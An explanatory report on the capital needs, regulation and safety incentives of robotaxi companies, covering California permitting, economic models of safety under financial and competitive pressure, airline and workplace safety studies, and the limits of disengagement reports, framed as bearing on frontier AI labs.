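# Capital needs, late revenue and safety culture in self-driving car companies, with the implications for AI labs

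## What robotaxi companies spend, and what a safety threshold is

A robotaxi is a driverless taxi that runs inside an area its operator has mapped and tested. In *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA) counted about 8,000 robotaxis in around 20 cities, after the world fleet had more than doubled in a year. Most paid services run in China and the United States. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. For several years its main rival was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, until General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

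Robotaxi companies spend billions of dollars over many years before passengers pay them much, and they decide for themselves much of what counts as safe enough. Does this kind of funding push them to loosen their safety standards, because every month of delay is expensive, or to protect those standards, because one bad crash could destroy everything they have spent money to build? Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar question. They have far larger revenues than any robotaxi company, but they also spend and commit far more capital, and they too write many of their own safety rules.

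### Where the money goes

The IEA estimates that the driver accounts for more than half the cost of an ordinary taxi service. A robotaxi company hopes to remove that cost, but it has to pay for sensors and computers in every car, more maintenance, and a control centre. Waymo's first commercial robotaxi, a Jaguar with 40 sensors, cost more than $100,000. Waymo's vehicles now cost around $70,000, and the Chinese company Baidu says it can build a robotaxi for under $30,000.

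The larger expense comes before a company carries its first paying passenger. Engineers have to write software that handles rare situations as well as ordinary traffic, and then show that it does. Industry leaders surveyed for McKinsey's *Where to next?* expected a robotaxi to need more than $3 billion of software investment before it was ready for the market. In an earlier McKinsey survey, *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, respondents put the total investment up to a first commercial launch at more than $5 billion. BCG's *Here at Last the Evolution of the Robotaxi* reports that some companies spent over $10 billion on research and development before they launched. Both consultancies advise the industry, and their figures are estimates that show only the rough scale of spending.

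Expanding to a new city is cheap by comparison, but slow. BCG estimates $15 million to $30 million per American city, mostly for software, connectivity and digital maps, so even fifteen cities would cost less than half a billion dollars. Getting approval for a service without a safety driver can take about two years, and so can setting up charging stations and parking and hiring staff, although a company can do some of this in parallel. After launch, operators typically add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city.

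BCG puts operational break-even at 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles, probably spread over 10 to 15 cities. At those growth rates, an operator already running in all of its cities would need between three and eight years to reach that size. Waymo had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. In the meantime, a kilometre costs roughly $5 to $10 to drive, and most operators price rides below cost to attract passengers. BCG also warns that a single major incident can delay expansion for years.

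Robotaxi companies still need people to clean and repair the cars, fetch them when they get stuck and help passengers. *Rethinking the Road* (2024) describes how researchers at George Washington University modelled a switch from taxis to robotaxis. They found that frontline jobs fell by 57% to 76%, but labour remained a significant cost. Companies also employ staff in operations centres to help driverless vehicles, which is known as remote assistance. In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo reported about 70 such agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles. They answer questions sent by the car's software, which can reject their advice. Salvador (2026) points out in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the cost of a journey falls if one employee can support many vehicles without making the service less safe. The number of vehicles assigned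 to each employee can therefore affect both cost and safety.

In the George Washington model, a robotaxi's competitiveness also depends largely on how much of the time it is in use and how many miles it drives in a year, because a parked fleet still costs money.

All this gives the decision to remove the safety driver unusual financial weight. During testing, a safety driver sits in the vehicle, watches the automated system and takes over when needed. While that person is there, the company pays for a driver, which is the main cost of an ordinary taxi, on top of the extra costs of a robotaxi. Driverless operation, meaning driving on public roads with no safety driver in the vehicle, gives the business a chance of making a profit, but it also removes the one person in the car whose job was to correct the software's mistakes.

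By 2020, 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on fully self-driving cars and earned little if any revenue from them, according to The Information, a technology news site. Waymo, Cruise and Uber had spent half of that. Around 2022, Transport Topics put the total at about $75 billion in *Driverless Car Development Taking Longer Than Anticipated*, but that included suppliers, so the two totals do not show how fast spending grew.

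At that stage most of these companies were pre-revenue, meaning they sold almost nothing. Waymo is now pre-profit: its sales do not cover its costs. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other ventures had $372 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Not all of that loss is Waymo's, but the division lost about $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, more than a decade after Waymo got its first California permit to test on public roads.

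Investors have gone on paying, often in instalments that let them decide each time whether to continue. Vidal and Gupta (2026), writing for the data company S&P Global, counted $23.26 billion of private equity investment in autonomous vehicles between 1 January and 28 April 2026, against $10.18 billion in the whole of 2025. Waymo raised $16 billion of it in one round. (The count is a broad one. It takes in suppliers and even a maker of unmanned boats.)

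### The steps to a paid driverless service, and who controls them

A company usually tests with a safety driver first, then with the driver's seat empty. It gives the public free rides, then starts charging, then expands to more cities. Two state agencies issue permits in California, where much of this history takes place. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy self-driving vehicles on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers in them as a service. *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), from the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), describes three levels of DMV permit and four of CPUC permit, which fit the steps as follows.

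| Step | DMV permit | CPUC permit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver, no public passengers | Testing with a safety driver | None |
| Driverless testing, no public passengers | Driverless testing | None |
| Free public rides | The testing permit that matches the vehicle, with or without a safety driver | Passenger testing, with or without a safety driver |
| Paid public rides | Deployment | Commercial deployment, with or without a safety driver |

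A DMV permit covers only the conditions the company named, such as area, type of road, speed and weather, and the DMV may revoke it if the cars drive outside them. In June 2025, 30 companies had permission to test with a safety driver, six to test without one, and only three to deploy.

For years a company could get all of these permits without meeting any numerical safety standard. SFCTA found in September 2025 that neither state agency had set a minimum level of performance, and that companies certified for themselves that their cars could drive safely in the conditions they had named. SFCTA is not neutral, because it is a local body with little say over the cars on its own streets and would like the state to be stricter, but the absence of a standard is a matter of record.

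The California DMV tightened its side of the process in April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must now test first with a safety driver and then without one, and must complete 50,000 miles in each phase before it applies to deploy ordinary cars. It must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV previously relied on suspending or revoking permits, but it can now also restrict a fleet's size or where, how fast and in what weather it drives.

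The mileage rule is easy for an established operator to meet. Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week in February 2026, enough to cover 50,000 miles in about two hours. The safety case matters more, because the DMV evaluates it and must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" before it allows deployment. The DMV did not define that phrase, according to the law firm Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The CPUC's requirements did not change.

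The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets safety standards for vehicles but does not issue permits for taxi services. It requires companies to report crashes, and its defect investigations can lead to recalls. As of September 2025, it had set no minimum standard for driving software. A company needs an exemption if its car does not meet the hardware standards, for instance because the car has no steering wheel. In July 2026, NHTSA granted an exemption to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for up to 2,500 vehicles a year over two years.

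### Safety thresholds and the signs that one has moved

Regulators therefore leave a large part of the decision to the company. A safety threshold is the evidence or measured level of risk that a company requires before it takes a riskier step, such as removing the driver. It could be a predicted injury rate below that of human drivers, or a certain number of test miles without a certain kind of failure. Safety culture is broader. It is how an organisation weighs safety against other goals in practice, and it shows in who can stop work, what people report and what managers reward. A company can have a strict threshold on paper and a poor safety culture if, for example, it promotes people who find ways around the threshold.

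Outsiders cannot see a company's safety culture directly and seldom see all of its safety threshold, but they can sometimes see five things that change when the company raises or lowers that threshold.

1. The written criterion for the next step. If a company rewrites it between one launch and the next, a comparison of the two versions may be enough to settle the matter.
2. The evidence that the company accepts. The wording of a criterion can stay the same while simulated miles replace road miles, or a manager's judgement replaces a test result. Sometimes the new evidence is better than the old, so a change here proves little until one knows the reason for it.
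3. Who can veto a launch. A head of safety who can refuse is a much stronger safeguard than one who advises the executive who promised the launch date to investors.
4. Whether the fleet stops after a serious event. Parked cars earn nothing, so a company that halts its own fleet is paying for its caution. If a regulator orders the halt, outsiders learn much less about the company.
5. What the company discloses, to whom, and how soon. Silence can have ordinary commercial motives. Waymo stopped publishing its local trip numbers in 2025, according to SFCTA, and any competitor would like to have them. Keeping part of what happened in a crash from the agency that is investigating it is far more serious.

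### Why it is hard to tell what funding does

Only three companies hold a deployment permit in California. With so few to compare, it is easy to mistake the character of one chief executive for a general effect of money. Serious crashes are also rare per mile driven, so a company could lower its safety threshold and run for months before having one, or keep a strict threshold and still have one by chance.

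The criteria are mostly private. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies in 2026 how often their remote staff step in to help the cars, and all seven refused to say. It also asked about latency, the delay in the link between a car and the person advising it. The reported averages ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and some companies, including Aurora and Tesla, gave no figure. Since no federal rule sets a limit, the senator's office concluded that each company had in effect chosen its own safety threshold. That goes a little further than the answers allow, because an average delay doesn't show the delay at which a company would take a car off the road. California has published one long series of figures on disengagements (switches out of automated mode because the technology failed or safety required a takeover), but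 it covers testing, not commercial service.

The last difficulty is that financial pressure seldom occurs without competitive pressure. Elizabeth Todd, a private equity lawyer whom Vidal and Gupta interviewed, described investment in the sector as "winner takes most", with the largest sums going to companies that can already generate revenue. In such a market, a company that falls behind a rival will usually run short of money too. A company that removes its safety drivers early may be worried about its next funding round or about a competitor's launch. Its managers may also have wrongly believed the technology was ready, which can happen at well-funded companies too. The most informative cases are those with only one of the two pressures, such as a company with a patient, wealthy owner and a rival close behind it, or one that is almost out of cash but has no competitor near.

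## What economics predicts about safety when profit is far off

Two groups of economic models give opposite predictions for a company whose profits are years away. In one group, the company maintains its safety threshold because it would lose valuable future profits after a bad crash. In the other, it loosens the threshold, either because other people would bear much of the loss or because it may run out of money before those profits arrive.

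### Future earnings as a reason for care

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would deliver the quality it promised if no court could force it to. They assumed that the firm's managers care about money and place no value on honesty, and that buyers cannot judge the product's quality until they have used it. The firm can cut its costs by making a worse product and still charge the full price, but only once, because the buyers tell one another and never return.

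Even this firm keeps its promise if the future profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-off gain. If it earns a profit of π every year, the interest rate is r and cheating would gain it G, the simplified condition is π/r > G. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $1 million a year is worth $20 million today, so the firm stays honest unless it can gain more than $20 million by cheating. But if competition has driven the price down to cost, π is zero, so the firm cheats because it has no future profit to lose.

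Capital intensity (how much a company must invest for each unit of revenue it earns or expects) is a poor guide to safety by itself. If a company has spent $10 billion on self-driving software, that money is gone whether or not its cars crash. A crash can still take away the company's continuation value, meaning what its future is worth to its owners. A company that spent $10 billion on a system nobody will ever pay to use has less at stake than one that spent $1 billion and expects to earn $1 billion a year. Klein and Leffler argue that investments a firm cannot resell, such as an expensive sign with its name on it, help to assure customers of quality. Such an investment works like collateral, but its value comes from the future sales the firm would lose by cheating.

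Profits also count for less the further off they are. A $10 billion profit due in ten years is worth about $6.1 billion today at an interest rate of 5%, but only about $1.6 billion at 20%, which is closer to the return that investors in a risky start-up might demand. Expected growth has the opposite effect. Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm has more to lose than its current sales suggest, and a robotaxi company that runs a few hundred cars at a loss and hopes to run 20,000 at a profit is an extreme case.

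Several of their assumptions fit self-driving cars badly. They assume that buyers learn of poor quality at once, but serious robotaxi crashes are too rare to reveal quickly that a company has lowered its safety threshold. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, objected that buyers must also know the firm's costs, which real customers seldom do. A robotaxi can also injure a pedestrian who was never a customer and so can't take their business elsewhere. One company's crash may frighten passengers away from all of them, and the company responsible has no reason to take full account of the others' losses.

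Klein and Leffler put the most serious exception in a footnote. If everyone knows the date on which a firm will close, the firm will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to lose. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for high quality in that period. That leaves the firm no reason to be honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. If customers know only that the firm will close some day, reputation can still keep it honest. A robotaxi company with six months of cash left is somewhere between these two cases, because it may find another investor.

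### Losses that fall on other people

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses accidents that do more harm than the responsible firm can pay for. Let x be the cost of the firm's care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm an accident does. The best level of care minimises the expected cost to society, x + p(x)·L. But a firm with assets of y, where y is less than L, can never pay more than y. If it considers only its own average cost, it minimises x + p(x)·y instead and takes too little care.

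In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. On a larger scale, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may decide to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Shavell found that firms with very few assets take no care, and that above that level care rises with assets.

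The problem is smaller where the law holds a firm liable only for negligence, because a firm that takes the required care escapes liability. That helps less if the required care is undefined, and for years American regulators set no minimum performance standard for self-driving software. Liability insurance can help if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and sets the premium accordingly. But a firm with few assets has little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

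The damages from one ordinary crash are small for a company that has raised billions of dollars. Limited liability probably matters more to a small start-up, or when a software fault causes many crashes at once. In both Shavell's model and Klein and Leffler's, a firm takes more care when it has more of its own to lose. Their predictions differ for a company with little cash and a promising future, because Shavell's model includes only the company's present assets in what it has to lose, while Klein and Leffler's also includes its much larger future earnings.

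A company close to failure may even prefer the riskier course. Jensen and Meckling explained why in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). When a company is in debt, its owners keep most of the gain from a successful gamble, while its lenders bear most of the loss from a failed one. Suppose a company has $100 million and owes $100 million. If it does nothing, its owners get nothing. If it stakes everything on a project with a one-in-ten chance of producing $500 million, and otherwise nothing, the company's average value falls from $100 million to $50 million. But the owners now get $40 million on average, because they would keep $400 million if the project succeeded.

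Robotaxi companies have relied mainly on shareholders and parent companies rather than loans, so the conflict with lenders is less acute. But a company that will close next month unless it impresses a new investor is in a similar position, because its owners lose little more if it launches early and fails than if it closes.

### Money that arrives in stages

In staged funding, investors pay in instalments. Each instalment depends on a date, a new decision by the investor or a milestone. Part of SoftBank's investment in Cruise, for example, depended on a milestone. Managers therefore have a reason to look successful just before each instalment is due.

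Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modelled a project funded in stages. Because the investor can abandon the project, the entrepreneur has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are ("window dressing"). In an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), they found that the entrepreneur always does this when the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares. Their remedy is a security that the investor can convert into a large part of the company's shares. Exaggerated results then make the investor more likely to convert, and the entrepreneur would lose much of the ownership. Yung (2018) concluded that staging can produce either more or less manipulation than funding without stages, and that manipulation in early rounds tends to persist.

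In these models, window dressing harms only the investors it misleads. Reaching a robotaxi milestone can also endanger other road users. The most convincing sign of progress a company can show is a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and to show it, a company might remove the safety driver too early.

### When it pays to delay a launch

A simple calculation shows how these forces combine. Suppose a company could launch a driverless service now or spend another year testing it. Waiting would reduce the chance of a ruinous crash by Δp, and a ruinous crash would destroy the company's continuation value, V. The extra year would cost C, the company's burn rate, which is the cash it consumes in a year beyond what it earns. There is also a chance, q, that its funding ends during the delay, in which case the company loses V without any crash. It does better by waiting if

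Δp·V > C + q·V

In the illustration below, a year's delay always costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of ruin by five percentage points.

| Continuation value (V) | Chance that funding ends (q) | Expected loss avoided by waiting (Δp·V) | Cost of waiting (C + q·V) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | 0 | $1.5 billion | $2 billion | Launch |
| $100 billion | 0 | $5 billion | $2 billion | Wait |
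| $100 billion | 4% | $5 billion | $6 billion | Launch |

The last company's future is as valuable as that of the company above it, and its cars are just as dangerous. It launches anyway because it has a small chance of losing its funding, and that future with it.

The prospect of large future profits encourages a company to delay for safety only if it can count on surviving the delay. Rearranging the inequality shows that the company waits if V > C/(Δp − q). With secure funding, that threshold is $40 billion. With a 4% chance that funding ends, it rises to $200 billion. If q is 5% or more, the company won't wait however large V is, because the delay adds at least as much risk of losing everything as it removes.

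Managers also have to guess Δp, and people who have spent years building a system may overestimate its safety. If the managers of the $100 billion company believed that another year of testing would reduce the risk by only one percentage point, they would launch even with secure funding, because launching now would save $2 billion and add only $1 billion in expected losses.

Harm to outsiders counts in this calculation only if it ruins the company. Let H be the average harm that an early launch would do to passengers, pedestrians and others and that the company would never pay for. Someone deciding on behalf of everyone would add H to the left-hand side. For the $30 billion company, waiting would become the better choice once H exceeded $500 million. But H can also be negative. If the cars already crash less often than human drivers, a year's delay leads to more deaths, and a company that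 waits to protect its own future is more cautious than the public should want.

### Airlines, injuries at work and buyouts

There are too few robotaxi companies to test these predictions statistically, but airlines are a reasonable substitute because their accidents are also rare and attract a lot of attention. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. It related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not distort the margin. The analysis allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes in safety over time.

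An airline profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate is less than two standard errors from zero, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which counts against good management as the explanation for both higher profits and fewer accidents.

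The link between profit and safety seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. The difference was clearer in reports of incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, a profit margin one percentage point higher went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while at large airlines higher profits went with more reports. Rose could not tell whether shortage of cash, limited liability or concern for reputation explained the results. One possible reason that small and large airlines differed is that federal inspectors left the largest less freedom to cut corners. If so, robotaxi companies resemble the small airlines, because robotaxi companies largely set their own standards for years.

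A later study by Madsen, of Brigham Young University, examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely when an airline's financial results were close to target. For every 10% by which the results missed or exceeded the target, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7%. Airlines that were doing much worse than in the recent past were therefore among the safest, the opposite of what we would expect if failing firms gambled. The pattern fits the window-dressing models better, since a small saving on safety is most tempting when it could decide whether the company hits its target.

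Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American companies across many industries. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22 percentage points of its assets), its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average rate. For injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, the figure was 6.5%. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt.

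But companies choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also examined three events that changed companies' cash for reasons largely unrelated to safety. In 2004 a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil producers could spend on their other businesses. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces the injury rate by about 8% to 12%. The oil test covers only 19 companies exposed to oil prices. Cohn and Wardlaw do not claim to have excluded every other explanation, but any other explanation would have to account for much the same pattern in three unrelated events.

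In their account, safety spending is easy to postpone when cash is short because it pays off slowly and managers find its benefit hard to measure. Pressure from lenders seems to have a similar effect. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans and lenders gained more control over them.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that workplaces became safer after private equity buyouts, even though the large debts that buyers usually add would be expected to make them more dangerous. The paper compared workplaces at 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007 with others of similar size in the same industries. Over the four years after a buyout, annual injuries per employee fell, relative to the comparison group, by between 11.1%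 and 15.0% of their earlier average. Surprise inspections also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer injuries.

The fall was smaller after buyouts that used more debt, though that estimate is less precise. Debt may have done some harm that other changes outweighed. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners monitored operations more closely and concentrated on the main business. The fall was larger at companies that many stock market analysts had followed and whose big shareholders had traded often. Leaving the stock market may have let managers plan further ahead, but Cohn and colleagues call this speculative.

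The companies in these studies all had customers and revenue, and they knew most of their hazards well. An airline that earns a little less can postpone maintenance. A robotaxi company that loses several dollars for every dollar of revenue is far outside the range of these studies, and no airline had to decide whether to remove a safety driver. The studies make it plausible that a shortage of money weakens safety, but their percentages do not apply to robotaxi companies. The buyout results also suggest that safety depends on who owns the company and how far ahead the owner plans.

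### Patient owners, and investors who want more risk

*Moonshots* (Wansley 2022) explains why self-driving cars need unusual owners. Wansley, who was general counsel of the self-driving company nuTonomy from 2016 to 2019, uses "moonshot" for a project to bring a new technology to market that needs new capital repeatedly over many years. Investors in such a project get little feedback along the way. A drug company can show its investors trial results, and a social network can show user growth, but years of work on a moonshot may yield mainly a list of failed approaches and the engineers' confidence in one that remains. A manager who expects investors to cancel the project halfway will choose a quicker one, even if she believes it is worth less.

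Ordinary venture capital does not solve this. Venture funds typically last ten years and fund companies in stages of 12 to 24 months, so they favour fast-growing businesses that they can sell soon. By 2022 most leading self-driving companies had adopted a different structure, which Wansley calls a venture carveout: a private company with one or two listed parent companies, outside investors and employee shareholders. General Motors made Cruise the first in 2018, and Waymo, Argo and Motional later took the same form. General Motors feared that driverless cars would disrupt its main business, so it wanted more than a financial return. Its commitment gave outside investors some confidence that Cruise could survive a setback.

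Wansley writes about innovation, but the carveout structure also affects safety. A committed parent lowers q, the chance that funding ends during a delay, and so makes it easier to wait. Alphabet, for example, funded Waymo for years before outside investors joined it. But investors in a carveout still pay in stages, and its employees generally cannot sell their shares until the company is sold or goes public, which gives the engineers a personal reason to get a product out. A parent can also lose patience, as when Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022 after Ford concluded that profitable full autonomy was much further away than it had once thought.

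A patient investor may also want the company to take more risk. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) argues that venture capitalists often persuade founders to pursue high-risk strategies. A venture fund can withstand many failures because most of its gains come from one or two companies that return at least ten times the investment. Failure is harder on a founder who has most of her savings and career in a single company. Venture capitalists therefore offer an implicit bargain in which a founder who pursues the high-risk strategy can sell some shares early if the company grows, keep the top job if it struggles, and expect some personal protection if it fails.

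Venture capitalists usually hold preferred stock, which adds to the pressure because it gives them first claim on the money if the company sells for a disappointing price. If their claim is $5 billion and the company would sell for only that much, the founder's shares are worth nothing, and a crash that destroyed the company would cost the founder nothing on those shares. The founder makes money on them only if the company becomes more valuable, which is much the same position as that of the owners of Jensen and Meckling's indebted company.

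This contradicts the older view that venture capitalists monitor and restrain founders. Broughman and Wansley support their theory with a formal model and examples of start-ups that defied regulators or grew at a huge loss, but they did not measure safety. The theory fits an independent start-up better than a company owned by a car manufacturer. Where it does apply, people outside the bargain bear uncompensated risks, and for a robotaxi company those people include everyone on the road.

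### Competition without money trouble

Competition can make a company hurry even if it has unlimited funds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI system in which money plays no part. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its system does not cause a disaster, which would be equally bad for every team. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

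If the teams can see one another's capability, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second, d. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team could win by reducing its own safety to just below s − d, for an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s·(1 − e). It has no reason to undercut the leader as long as s is no greater than d/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the winning system has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If the two best teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that extra teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that better information about rivals can too.

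The model overstates the pressure on robotaxi companies for two reasons. A company can still start a service in a city where a rival already operates, even if investors expect the winner to take most of the market. And a ruinous crash hurts mainly the company that has it, so a cautious company may gain by letting a rival launch first and discover the problems.

One can add competition to the earlier inequality. Let k be the share of the company's future value that rivals would capture during a year's delay. The company then does better by waiting only if

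Δp·V > C + (q + k)·V

Competition and insecure funding have the same effect on the decision. A company with secure funding and k of 4% makes the same choice as one with no rivals and q of 4%. Changes in a company's circumstances can help distinguish the two pressures. New funding lowers q and barely changes k. A rival's closure lowers k, but it may raise q if investors take it as a sign that the whole industry is in trouble.

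## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

A company can make its short-term results look better, as Cornelli and Yosha's model predicts, only if it has a result that investors can see and managers can influence. California's rules for testing self-driving cars, which took effect in September 2014, gave companies such a result. Until 2026, companies that tested there had to report each year how many miles their cars had driven in automated mode and the number of disengagements. Journalists divided the miles by the disengagements to compare the companies.

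### What the companies had to count

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement in a car with a safety driver as the automated mode switching off because the technology had failed, or because the driver had to take control immediately to operate the car safely. In a driverless car, a disengagement occurred when someone had to deactivate the technology for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

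Every company with a testing permit had to file a report by 1 January for the twelve months to the end of November. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, a plain-language account of what happened, and whether the software, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger had started it. It also listed each car's automated miles by month.

The reports omitted much of what the cars did. Companies did not have to include driving under a deployment permit, such as paid service. According to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), they could also omit driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation. Remote assistance did not count as a disengagement if the automated mode stayed on while an employee sent guidance to the car. A safety driver's takeover counted only if safety had required it, and the company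 decided whether it had.

That last judgement can greatly change a company's rate. Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary. The blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* explains that Waymo replayed each takeover in a simulator to see what the car would have done by itself. In some cases the car would have hit something, in others it would only have blocked traffic, and in others there was no problem.

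Suppose two companies have identical cars, and each company's safety drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. Both companies read the reporting rule honestly. The first replays every takeover, concludes that safety required only ten of them, and reports one disengagement per 10,000 miles. The second reports all 100, or one per 1,000 miles, because it thinks a trained driver who felt the need to take over is the best judge of what safety required.

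Even the California DMV did not read its old disengagement rule consistently. Its 2026 *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the old rule's text is narrower.

Disengagement rates also depend on the roads, because people usually have to intervene less often on highways than in crowded cities. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco. Excluding paid service could make a successful company look worse. Once a company has a deployment permit, its most reliable driving can leave the count, and the remaining driving is likely to include whatever its cars cannot yet do well.

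The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) put Waymo's driving between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025 at 61.5 million miles. All companies together reported only about 23 million test miles for the three years to November 2025, so more than half of Waymo's miles must have been missing from the disengagement reports.

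### The figures, and how much chance could explain

Waymo's rate improved from 5,600 miles per disengagement for 2017 to about 11,000 for 2018. For 2019 it reported 13,219, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. Cruise reported 12,221 for 2019, more than double its 2018 rate, and 28,520 for 2020. Zoox's rate for 2019 was about 1,700.

The last reports under the old rule covered December 2024 to November 2025. The mileages and counts below come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...* by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that opposes Uber's attempt to limit its liability for crashes, but the group took the data from the DMV.

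| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 17,000 to 22,000 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The ranges in the last column show how much of each result could be luck. If disengagements happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. Zoox's count of 20 is then compatible, at the 95% level, with a true average between 12.2 and 30.9. Dividing Zoox's miles by those numbers gives 99,000 and 39,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo had far more disengagements, so its range is much narrower.

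The ranges for Zoox and Waymo do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between their rates. The true ranges are probably somewhat wider, because one software fault can cause many disengagements before engineers fix it. But even precise rates would not show which company was safer if the two tested on different roads and for different purposes, and used different criteria for reporting takeovers.

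The rate also doesn't account for severity. Software under test often disengages when one of its internal checks fails, even if the car would have handled the situation. Such a disengagement counts as much as a takeover that prevents the car from hitting a pedestrian.

The figures also seem to cover only test cars with somebody ready to take over, and to leave out driverless testing. The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, while the DMV's total for the year was more than 9 million, of which 4.2 million were driverless.

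Comparing a company with its own past is safer if it has not changed its routes or its way of counting. Apple went from one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. For the first half of 2018 it reported every kind of disengagement, including ordinary software warnings, and then it began to track only the significant ones. Some of the improvement may be real, but nobody outside Apple can tell how much. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could mean worse software, harder roads or stricter counting.

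### Why a company short of money might improve the number

Investors cannot easily inspect driving software, but the disengagement rate, which the state published every year, gave them a quick way to compare a company with its rivals. The DMV warned against using it that way. Even so, a start-up about to ask for another instalment of funding had an obvious reason to want a better rate.

Better software improves the rate, but slowly and at great expense. A company can improve it more cheaply by driving more of its Californian miles on easy roads and doing its difficult testing in another state or in simulation. It can also classify fewer takeovers as necessary for safety. These choices mislead investors and the public but don't make the test cars more dangerous.

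Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and earlier the head of Google's project, told Claims Journal that measuring progress by disengagements creates an "odd incentive" and that drivers feel pressure not to intervene. A safety driver who waits a second longer to see whether the car will correct itself may improve the company's disengagement rate, but the delay reduces the protection the driver is there to provide. Knowing that managers care about the rate is enough to make drivers hesitate, even if nobody orders them to.

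There is little evidence that companies did any of this to get funding. Urmson was describing an incentive rather than a case of a company acting on it. Apple did change what it counted, but it was one of the richest companies in the world and had no need to impress investors with a test fleet. Arizona and Florida became testing hubs partly because they did not require disclosure. Avoiding publicity is different from manipulating a figure, but it meant that the public learned how often Uber's cars in Arizona needed human intervention only after one of them had killed someone.

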